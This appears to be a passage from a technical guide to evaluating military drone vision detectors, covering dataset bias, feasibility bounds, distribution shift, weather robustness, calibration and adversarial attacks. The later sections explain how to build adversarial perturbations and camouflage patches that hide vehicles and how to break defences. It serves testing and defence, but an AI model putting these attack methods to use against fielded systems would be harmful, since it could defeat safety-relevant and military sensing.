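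That rule of thumb can fail for the rare targets that matter most to a military user. If a dataset has 10 launchers, all in desert, and 990 trucks, split evenly between desert and farmland, the normalised value is only 0.12, but the network can still learn that launchers never stand on farmland. A table of counts makes the problem easy to see because it shows zero launchers on farmland.

The measure also works only for properties that someone has recorded. DataEval's documentation gives the example of a sensor display whose aiming marks appear in the image once an operator has found a target. A network can learn to detect the marks, and few people would think to record them as metadata.

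The right response to a strong link depends on its cause. If the launchers were filmed in the desert only because the test range is there, the remedy is to film some elsewhere. If the enemy keeps them in the desert, the link is part of the task, and the tester can only report that the detector's performance on launchers elsewhere is unknown.

DataEval can also search for thinly covered regions by looking for images whose embeddings have few close neighbours. One version of this search always flags a fixed percentage of the images, so the number of flags does not measure how good the dataset is. The search only examines images in the dataset, so it cannot detect that a condition such as snow is missing altogether. To find missing conditions, testers have to compare the dataset with the operational design domain, condition by condition.

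### Feasibility

Sometimes no model could meet the requirement. From 400 metres, two types of truck may produce the same few pixels, and even the best possible classifier would then mislabel some of them. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on the given features. Computing it exactly would require the true probability of each class for every possible image, so DataEval estimates bounds on it instead.

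One bound uses the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each image the label of the most similar other image. Suppose this method is wrong 18% of the time in a problem with two classes. In a very large sample, an image and its nearest neighbour have practically the same features. If 90% of the vehicles with those features are of type A and 10% of type B, the best possible classifier always answers A and is wrong 10% of the time. The image and its neighbour, however, are two separate draws, and their labels differ with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Working backwards from the 18% gives

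Bayes error ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.18)) / 2 = (1 − 0.8) / 2 = 10%.

If some images are clear and others are impossible to classify reliably, the same 18% implies a higher Bayes error, up to 18%. No classifier can therefore exceed 90% accuracy on these features, so a 95% requirement cannot be met. The agency would need a better camera, different features or a lower requirement.

The bound holds in the limit of large samples. In a small sample, the nearest neighbour is often not very near, which tends to raise the error rate, so the calculated bound may be too high and rule out a requirement that a good model could meet. The result also depends on the embedding, and trying a second one costs little compared with buying new sensors.

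Only the lower bound can rule out a requirement, although DataEval's documentation states that no classifier can meet a requirement if the upper bound exceeds the permitted error. If the agency asked for 85% accuracy, the upper bound of 18% would exceed the permitted 15%, but the true Bayes error might be only 10%. DataEval's *Performance Limits* also prints the general formula for the lower bound with an extra factor of 2 under the root. For this example, that formula would give a lower bound of 23.5%, which is impossible because it is higher than the upper bound.

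For object detectors, DataEval has an experimental substitute that crops each vehicle to its correct bounding box and measures how well a classifier identifies the crops. A real detector also has to find the vehicles, so it should do worse, which makes the classifier's score an estimated ceiling on the detector's. A better classifier might raise that ceiling. According to OpenTeams' *dataeval Feasibility Tutorial*, the feasibility function in checkmaite supports only image classification until an upgrade to a newer version of MAITE, so the drone's testers would have to use DataEval directly.

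A related tool estimates whether more training data would help. It trains a model on growing portions of the data and fits the curve c × n^(−m) + c₀ to the model's error, where n is the number of images. If the fit gives c = 2, m = 0.4 and c₀ = 0.06, the model would reach 89% accuracy with 10,000 images and need about 17,700 for 90%. It would never reach 95%, because the error cannot fall below 6% however many images of the same kind the contractor buys.

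### Shift

DataEval's fourth function compares new data with the training data. Suppose the drone's unit moves to another region and sends back 500 images. Chance alone would make these differ somewhat from the training images, so a two-sample test estimates whether chance could plausibly explain a difference as large as the one observed.

DataEval's *Distribution Shift* includes a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which uses embeddings to compare the training images with new ones. It gives every pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, adds the average similarities within the two sets, and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the training images, 0.62 within the new ones and 0.50 between the two sets, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. Two sets from the same source would give a value near zero.

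To check whether chance could explain a value of 0.22, the software pools all the images, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates the value. It does this perhaps a thousand times. If only four of the random splits give 0.22 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the test indicates a shift. The test assumes that the images are independent. Successive video frames are not, so the test may indicate a shift merely because the new images come from a different flight.

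A real shift need not reduce accuracy. The fields in the new region may be a different shade of green, which changes every embedding while the trucks stay just as easy to find. With enough images, the test will also detect differences too small to matter. But accuracy can fall without much of a shift, for example if the enemy starts using a civilian type of truck that was already in the images, always labeled "civilian".

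DataEval also has a test for whether a classifier's confidence in its answers has dropped. The test doesn't respond to the shade of the fields, but it misses cases in which the model is wrong with high confidence. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, someone has to label a sample of the new images and score the model on them.

### Synthetic images

Developers can make synthetic images with 3D simulation or generative AI. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on 449 real photographs (*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, 2026). They measured its performance by mean average precision, which rises as a detector finds more vehicles of each type and draws fewer false boxes, up to a perfect score of 100.

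| Training images | 8 real images per type | 24 real images per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, simulated and AI-generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The detector scored 26.6 when trained on 2,250 simulated images and no real ones. It scored more than twice as high when trained on 120 real photographs, eight of each type. Adding simulated images to real ones helped, especially when real images were fewest, but simulated images were a poor replacement for real ones. Most of the photographs showed vehicles from close up, so the scores don't apply to images taken by a drone at 400 metres.

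The experiment concerned training. Researchers have done much less work on whether synthetic images can replace real ones in a test, according to Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. They cite work in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests, but stress that the conclusions are only as good as the simulation. Synthetic images are most useful when a tester wants to change one thing, such as the light, and keep everything else the same.

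*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) shows how to check simulated low-light images. The researchers darkened well-lit photographs using a physical model of camera noise, then compared a person detector's scores on these and on photographs taken in real low light. The scores were statistically indistinguishable except on a strict measure that requires the detector's boxes around people to fit very closely. One possible reason is that the darkened images kept the precise boxes annotators had drawn on the well-lit originals.

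The agency could check its synthetic haze in the same way, using a few hundred real images taken on a hazy day. It cannot do this for an enemy launcher that nobody has photographed from the air, so a good score on synthetic images of that launcher may depend more on how the simulator draws it than on how well the detector works.

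## How does a vision model behave when weather, sensors and viewpoint change?

Natural robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its images get worse for ordinary reasons, such as haze, a vibrating camera or a higher flight path, with no enemy involved. Real images from every condition would make the best test, but a test office can't arrange to photograph, for example, five densities of fog at four altitudes. Testers therefore also degrade clear images that are already labelled, as in the earlier haze test.

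### How NRTK degrades an image

The crudest way to simulate camera noise is to add random noise of equal strength to every pixel. *SNIC* (2025) explains that real camera noise comes partly from the random arrival of photons and partly from the electronics. The photon noise grows with brightness. If a pixel in a sunlit field collects 10,000 electrons on average, the count varies randomly by about 100, the square root of the average. A pixel in the shade of a wood that collects 100 electrons varies by only about 10. Noise set to match the field is therefore ten times too strong in the shade, where it would hide trucks that the real camera still shows.

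Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which supplied the haze in the MAITE test, takes its camera model from the pyBSM library. According to pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts*, the library models light's path from the scene through the atmosphere and the lens to the sensor. Turbulence, vibration, the lens and the detector each spread a point of light into a small smudge. For each, pyBSM calculates an optical transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that survives at each level of detail. These shares multiply, so if three sources of blur each preserve 80% of the contrast in details the size of a truck's cab, 51% survives (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The simulated sensor then turns the light into electrons, adds noise and rounds the result to the available brightness levels. Since pyBSM can only make an image worse, a tester can turn pictures taken at 100 metres into plausible ones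 from 400 metres, but not the reverse.

The settings in Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* are physical quantities. One example sets vibration to 8 microradians, and an engineer could measure the vibration of the drone's camera mount for comparison. Many other tools offer only severity levels from 1 to 5. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such levels alter a picture. In one widely used set, the colour-saturation change is weaker at level 3 than at level 2 on all three of the paper's measures. Two libraries' versions of "Gaussian blur" also differ in strength at the same level. A contractor's statement that a detector is "robust up to severity 3" therefore means little unless it names the software.

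For haze, NRTK uses a simpler model that does not attempt full atmospheric physics, according to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*. The usual formula fades each pixel towards the colour of the haze:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is the clear pixel, A the colour of the haze, β its density and d the distance to the object. Unless the tester supplies a map of distances, NRTK sets d to 1 everywhere. It also takes A from the average colour of the image, which over farmland gives a greenish-brown haze, so the tester should set a light grey instead.

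A less obvious flaw is that the formula fades the noise in the clear picture, whereas a real camera adds noise after the light has crossed the haze. Real hazy images are therefore noisier than synthetic ones, which makes the synthetic test slightly too easy. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) lists this type of mismatch, between effects applied in sequence and effects that occur together, among the toolkit's known limitations.

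### Finding the boundary

The test agency can now find out how much haze the drone's detector tolerates. Suppose the agency took all 2,000 of its images looking straight down from 400 metres. The haze in the earlier test left 60% of the original contrast, so βd was 0.51. A common definition puts visibility at 3.9/β, the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. Here that is 3.9 × 400 / 0.51, or about 3.1 km. The agency repeats the test at other strengths and gets these (invented) results:

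| Haze strength, βd | Visibility | Contrast left at 400 m | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 15.6 km | 90% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 7.8 km | 82% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 km | 74% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 3.9 km | 67% | 84% |
| 0.51 | 3.1 km | 60% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 km | 45% | 55% |

As haze strength increases, the share of vehicles found falls slowly at first and then steeply. It drops below the required 90% at a haze strength of about 0.23, where visibility is about 6.7 km. With 3,000 vehicles, the margin of error is at least one percentage point, so the true share at 7.8 km could be 90% rather than 91%. A cautious agency would therefore replace "dry weather" in the operational design domain with "visibility of at least 8 km".

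Throughout the sweep, the agency must keep the detector's confidence threshold at the setting the drone will use. It must also count false alarms at every step, because the specification limits them. The steps have to be close enough together to show where the detector starts to fail. pyBSM's own atmosphere model uses coded conditions, such as 23 km and 5 km of visibility. If the agency tested just those two, it would learn only that the detector passes at one and fails at the other.

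### Mean average precision

Most published studies plot mean average precision (mAP) instead of the share of vehicles found. To calculate it, the software sorts all predicted boxes of one class from highest to lowest confidence. After each box, it computes recall (the share of real objects found so far) and precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class, and the mean over all classes is mAP.

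Suppose an image set contains four trucks and the detector draws four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 after the first box, 1 after the second, and 3/4 after the fourth, when the detector finds its third truck. The truck it never finds counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69.

Under mAP@0.5, a predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the real object is at least 0.5. The stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also depends on how tightly the boxes fit. Because mAP covers all confidence thresholds, it is good for comparing detectors but cannot show whether the drone meets its specification at the one confidence threshold it uses.

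Test results also depend on what the model is scored against. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, an NRTK tutorial by RichardWebster and Veenhuis, increases haze in 30 steps on one drone photograph. The mAP@0.5 falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero at a haze strength of about 2.5. The tutorial scores the model against its own 23 detections on the clear image, so the curve starts at 1.0 however many objects the model missed in that image. An agency that copies the method needs to use human labels instead. The tutorial also attributes the continued detection of objects near the bottom of the frame to a distance map, but its code never passes one to NRTK, so the haze in that run was uniform.

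Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, ran a much larger test. They trained a detector on clear video of drones filmed from the ground, then tested it on separate videos with synthetic fog at ten densities. They trained a second version on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The table gives mAP@0.5:0.95, averaged over three training runs.

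| Fog density, β | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The lightest fog caused a third of the total drop in performance, and the third-lightest caused 70%. A test with only clear air and thick fog would have missed how early the detector fails. But the sweep included no fog densities between zero and 0.05, where an agency looking for a boundary would need them most. The detector failed mainly by missing drones. Its recall fell from 92% to 38% at a density of 0.07, while its remaining correct boxes fitted about as well as before.

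The exact densities do not carry over to real weather, because the synthetic fog was thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were, regardless of their distance. With uniform fog the curve had a similar shape, but the detector scored 0.492 instead of 0.373 at the lightest density. The measured benefit of training on foggy images is probably also too high, because the second version was trained and tested on the same kind of artificial fog.

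### Combinations and viewpoints

A sweep changes one factor and holds the others constant, which can hide serious failures. Suppose the agency also has images from 100 metres and gets these results:

| Altitude | Clear air | Visibility of 3.1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 96% | 94% |
| 400 m | 93% | 78% |

In clear air at 100 metres, the detector finds 96% of trucks. Raising the altitude to 400 metres lowers this by 3 points, and adding haze at 100 metres lowers it by 2. With both changes, the detector finds only 78%, which fails, whereas adding the separate losses would predict a passing 91%. At 400 metres the light crosses four times as much haze, and each truck covers a sixteenth as many pixels, so the detector has less detail to use when contrast drops.

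The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Five factors with ten steps each require 100,000 tests, and five with three steps each require 243. In the three-step case, engineers can cover every pair of settings in fewer than 20 tests, but they may miss failures that occur only when three factors combine.

For ImageNet-ES, a collection that *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes, researchers used real cameras to photograph each scene at all 27 combinations of three sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added 192,000 photographs under more varied lighting. A shutter speed of a quarter of a second can make a dark scene usable but overexpose a bright one, so its effect on accuracy can't be judged in isolation.

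Changes in viewpoint are harder to simulate. Lowering an image's resolution can mimic higher altitude, and *From Pixels to Planes* (2024) used satellite images at 0.3 to 2.4 metres per pixel to look for the coarsest resolution at which a detector still finds aircraft. But no filter can show the side of a truck that was photographed from above. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists an unfamiliar viewing angle as a risk but gives no NRTK function to simulate it.

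To test how a model handles changes in viewpoint, testers need real flights or a three-dimensional scene that they can render from any position. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) rendered 55,187 images of cities in different seasons and weather. They used the scenes and camera paths of an earlier collection, so each frame with bad weather has a matching frame in clear weather. An agency could use the same approach to keep the weather constant and move the camera.

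### Simulated and real weather

The value of all these tests depends on whether a detector that fails in artificial haze also fails in real haze. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared many models that label every pixel of a street scene. It scored each model on clear photographs altered with 15 artificial corruptions, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. It also calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

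| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The researchers conclude from the average correlation that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones. That is reasonable for choosing the generally sturdier of two models, but the correlation for fog is only 0.35, which accounts for 12% of the variation between models and is of little use to an agency concerned with fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A boundary such as 8 km of visibility depends on the scores themselves, and even a high correlation would not show that scores under artificial and real conditions match.

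Synthetic fog can look realistic to people and still differ from real fog in ways that affect a detector. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a fog simulator whose images people preferred to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. They trained detectors on this fog and then on real fog. At the usual learning rate, the detectors retained patterns learned from the synthetic fog that made them worse on real fog. At ten times that rate, they did slightly better than detectors trained on real fog alone, by at most 0.0117 mAP.

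Sprinkler tests use real water but can still be unrealistic. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at a German test site for self-driving cars, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm of rain an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm. In their own experiment, rainfall at a single setting varied within an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. Testers who want to fly the drone in 50 mm of rain an hour should measure the rain along the camera's line of sight.

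NRTK's developers acknowledge this gap. As of February 2026, they had verified that the software computes what it should, but comparisons with real degraded images were still in progress. They recommend the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, but not as the only source of validation or for certification. The drone's agency could use its haze sweep to choose when to make its few real flights, in this case on days with visibility between 5 and 10 km.

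### Saliency maps

A sweep shows where a detector fails, but not what the detector relies on. A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it influences the output. If the detector recognises launchers by the desert around them, the map should highlight the desert.

One way to make such a map is to hide random parts of the image and watch the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced this method, called RISE, in 2018:

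S(x) = (1 / (N·p)) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(x)

Here I is the image, Mᵢ is one of N random masks with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The model's score for the masked image is f, and p is the average mask value. The importance of pixel x is the average score over the masks that leave x visible. If the score averages 0.7 when a truck's cab is visible and 0.45 when a patch of road is, the cab matters more.

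RISE needs a single score, but a detector returns a list of boxes. In 2021, Petsiuk and colleagues solved this with a variant called D-RISE. The tester picks one box to explain, and the software runs the detector on each masked image and finds the most similar box in the output. The similarity combines the overlap with the chosen box, the agreement on the class and the detector's confidence that an object is there. This similarity replaces f. If the detector missed a truck, the tester can use a box that a person drew around it.

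XAITK, JATIC's explanation toolkit, includes D-RISE, which needs only black-box access and so works on a contractor's detector behind a MAITE wrapper. But D-RISE is slow. The small detector in the NRTK tutorial took 54 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, so one map with 5,000 masks would take about four and a half minutes.

Other methods use white-box access to trace the output back through the network, and some of the saliency maps they produce are misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several of these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so the maps should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed with the upper layers randomised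 and still traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test.

RISE is less exposed to this failure because it uses only the model's outputs. But its grey patches make an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the patches themselves.

Saliency maps are still useful for generating hypotheses. If the maps suggest that the detector relies on trucks' shadows, the agency can erase the shadows in 200 images and count how many trucks the detector then misses. Unlike the map, that count is evidence of whether the detector relies on shadows. Kitware planned to combine its two toolkits in a similar way, using maps to help explain failures found with NRTK. Maps that fail the weight test can show an operator where the edges in a picture are, but they should not be used to draw conclusions about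 what the model learned.

### Calibration

Operators also need to know how far to trust each box. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The software sorts boxes into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes. Suppose the drone's detector draws 1,000 boxes on clear images and 1,000 on hazy ones:

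| Average confidence in bin | Clear: boxes | Clear: correct | Hazy: boxes | Hazy: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 93% | 200 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 72% | 400 | 55% |
| 0.55 | 200 | 50% | 400 | 35% |

On clear images, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.029. In haze, it is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.19. Haze lowers the detector's average confidence from 0.81 to 0.71, but it lowers accuracy much more, from 78% to 52%.

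This happens because developers match confidence to accuracy on particular data. A common correction, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on a validation dataset. If that dataset contains only clear images, the constant may not match confidence to accuracy in haze. Ovadia and colleagues compared many such methods on increasingly distorted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Calibration worsened with every method as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, but it multiplies the computing load, which is a problem on a small drone.

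A useless detector can also have a low ECE. If half of its boxes are correct and it gives each one a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero, but the operator cannot tell a good box from a bad one. ECE also covers only the boxes that the detector draws, so a truck it misses doesn't affect the score. Missed drones were the main failure in the fog experiment of Levy Birkental and colleagues, so the agency has to report recall next to ECE at every step of its haze sweep.

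## How well does a model withstand deliberate attack, and what can be proved?

The haze sweep tests the drone's detector against weather, which doesn't adapt to the detector. An enemy can search a vast number of possible changes for one that makes the detector fail, so testers have to search too. They can run attacks, which try to find a harmful change, or use a formal verifier, which tries to prove that none exists.

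### The threat model

Testers first have to write down what the attacker may do. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and method.

An attacker may want any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Against the drone, an enemy might want a truck to go undetected, a bus to be identified as a truck, or so many false boxes to appear that the operator gives up. Each goal needs its own test, because a model's success against one is little evidence that it will withstand the others.

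An enemy who has only watched the drone fly knows almost nothing about its network, but one who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy the weights from its computer. A cautious agency assumes this will happen and tests with white-box access if the contract allows it.

Most studies limit the attacker's changes with a norm, which measures the size of a change. Suppose an attacker alters two of the numbers in an image, one by 6 brightness levels and the other by 8. The L0 norm counts the altered numbers (2), the L1 norm adds up the changes (14), the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares (√(36 + 64) = 10), and the L∞ norm is the largest single change (8). An L∞ limit of 8/255, which is common in research, lets the attacker alter every number in the image by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

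People can barely see such a change, so a truck is still a truck and the tester can keep the original label. Reusing labels makes up for the lack of a test oracle, because even a million altered images need no new ones. But such limits exclude simple camouflage like mud on a truck, which changes a few hundred pixels by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Following the gradient

Once the testers have fixed the threat model, the attack becomes an optimisation problem:

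maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x is the image, y the correct answer, f the model and ε the limit. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, whereas an attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. To hide a truck, the tester can choose a loss that rises as the detector's confidence in its boxes around that truck falls.

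The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues established as a test in 2018:

1. Add random noise to the image, within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each number in the image whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a small step, say 2 levels, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 255. This is the projection.
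5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 20 to 100 times, then start again from different noise and keep the worst result.

With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 in four steps, and it stays there as long as the gradient points upwards.

Each change is small, but together they push the output in one direction. A very simple model might multiply each of an image's 1,228,800 numbers by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the weights are all the same size, but some are negative. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 8 levels typically moves the total by 8 × √1,228,800, or about 8,900, times the size of one weight, because the changes mostly cancel out. If an attacker matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, the total moves by 8 × 1,228,800, or about 9.8 million, times the size of one weight, which is about 1,100 times as far. Real networks are more complicated,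 but the example shows why a detector that works well despite camera noise can still fail under PGD.

### Attacks without gradients

A tester with black-box access can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it. The ZOO attack raises one number in the image slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the model's scores for the two versions. Doing this for every number in one of the drone's images would take almost 2.5 million queries per step, so practical versions sample a few numbers or directions at a time.

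Some systems return a label but no score. For these, the Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original photograph of the truck, checking at each step that the label stays wrong. The final image looks very much like the original, but the model still misclassifies it.

Testers can also attack a substitute network whose weights they have and then try the altered images on the real one. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

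### Patches

A patch covers only a small part of the image, but within that area its pixels may take any value. Since the drone sees a truck from many angles and in changing light, a pattern tuned to one photograph would stop working as soon as the drone moved. The optimisation therefore looks for the pattern p with the highest average loss over many random transformations t:

maximise the average over t of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y),

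where A places the transformed pattern on the image. At every step, the program inserts the pattern into a batch of images, each time with a different rotation, size, brightness and blur. It averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. This method, expectation over transformation, can also use many different images, which gives what Machado and colleagues call a universal perturbation, one that works on images it was not made for.

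The threat model includes the range of transformations, which people easily overlook. If the program tilted the pattern by up to 30 degrees, the result is weak evidence about a view from 60 degrees. The agency should report how many trucks the detector misses at each angle and light level, and compare this with how many it misses when they carry a plain grey patch of the same size, which also hides part of the truck. Only a trial with a printed patch and a real camera can show whether the effect carries over to the field.

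### ART, HEART and AutoAttack

IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) collects these methods in one library. The manual for an early version, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), lists 18 attacks, including PGD, ZOO, Boundary, HopSkipJump and a patch attack. It also lists defences and detectors for evasion and poisoning. Like MAITE, ART wraps each model in a fixed interface, so the tester can change the attack without rewriting the rest of the code.

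The defence version is the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM created it with the JATIC program for military uses such as drones and surveillance, and aligned it with open standards so that it fits into wider tests. In a MAITE test, an attack can replace the haze augmentation. An augmentation receives only a batch of images and their labels, but an attack also needs the model, so the tester has to supply it beforehand.

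ART leaves the tester to choose an attack and its settings, which is a common source of error. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration, three that use gradients and one that uses only the model's scores. The gradient attacks include two versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the best-known public ranking of robust models, cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all of developers' published robustness figures for their own defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which presents a new defence, still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. But AutoAttack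 is made for classifiers, so the drone's testers would have to adapt its losses to a detector.

Attacks on images also don't transfer easily to other military data. An attacker trying to fool a malware classifier, for example, can't make small numerical changes to a file, as they would to an image, and expect it to still run. In *URET*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) treat such an attack as a search through edits that keep the input valid. They also tested a defence that trains a model on numerical features altered by an image-style attack, without checking that any real input could have those features. The defence raised accuracy on valid altered inputs only from 19% to 29%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 92% to 82%.

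### Why weak attacks flatter a model

Every attack gives an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images. If a PGD attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 900, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a better attack makes the same model misclassify 620, the figure falls to 28%. Anyone who wants a high score therefore has a reason to use a weak attack, and many researchers have used one by accident.

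The usual cause of a misleadingly good test result is a masked gradient. Suppose the contractor protects a classifier by rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the classifier appears highly robust. But a change of 8 levels can still get through. A pixel at 118 rounds to 112, while one at 126 rounds to 128, so the rounding doubles the change. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when calculating the gradient and includes it when checking the result.

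Many early defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how to bypass them with approximate gradients, as Eykholt and colleagues recount. In a late 2020 snapshot of the RobustBench ranking, four published defences kept between 89% and 94% accuracy on clean images but between 0% and 1.4% under AutoAttack, about the same as an undefended model. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with attacks adapted to each one, even though the defences' developers had tried to design such attacks themselves. ART's manual still lists rounding, under the name "feature squeezing", among its defences, so a method's presence in a library doesn't mean it works.

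Machado and colleagues base their advice to evaluators largely on the work of Carlini and colleagues, whose guidance from 2019 leads to a short list of checks. The drone's agency could require all of them from the contractor:

- Attack everything between the camera and the output, including any resizing, compression or defensive filter.
- Raise ε to 128 levels. This is enough to turn every image into the same grey, so accuracy has to collapse. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
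- Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
- Compare white-box with black-box attacks. If the black-box attack does better, masked gradients are the likely reason, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Have someone who knows the defence design an attack against it, and give that person enough time.
- Report accuracy on clean images next to robust accuracy.

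Software can do part of this. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes an automatic check that detected 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. It also tested ten models under several norms and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points to the worst case, so a result for one norm should not be used in place of results for the others. Adaptive attacks, the second-to-last item on the list, are hard to automate. RobustBench doesn't require them because they take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them. It excludes types of model that are hard to attack in a standard way, such as those with zero gradients or random outputs, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. A military agency can't exclude a contractor's model because it is hard to test, so it has to pay for the adaptive attack.

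### The state of the leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 robust models in RobustBench. Most of the progress in robustness has come from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

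| Images and limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary model on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

In late 2020, the best model in the first category had a robust accuracy of 65.9%, and the gain since then has been modest. AutoAttack still turns a right answer into a wrong one on about 18% of the tiny pictures, using changes that people hardly notice. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may no longer include the best defences.

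Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the category. Even a 4-point loss would take the drone's detector from 93% to 89%, below its specification. If a contract sets a minimum accuracy for clean images but none for attacked ones, the contractor has an incentive to deliver the less robust model.

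### Proving that no attack exists

No number of failed attacks proves that a model is safe. Formal verification is meant to supply that proof by showing, for one image and one limit on how much it may be changed, that no change within the limit alters the model's answer. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends such methods as a complement to physical tests.

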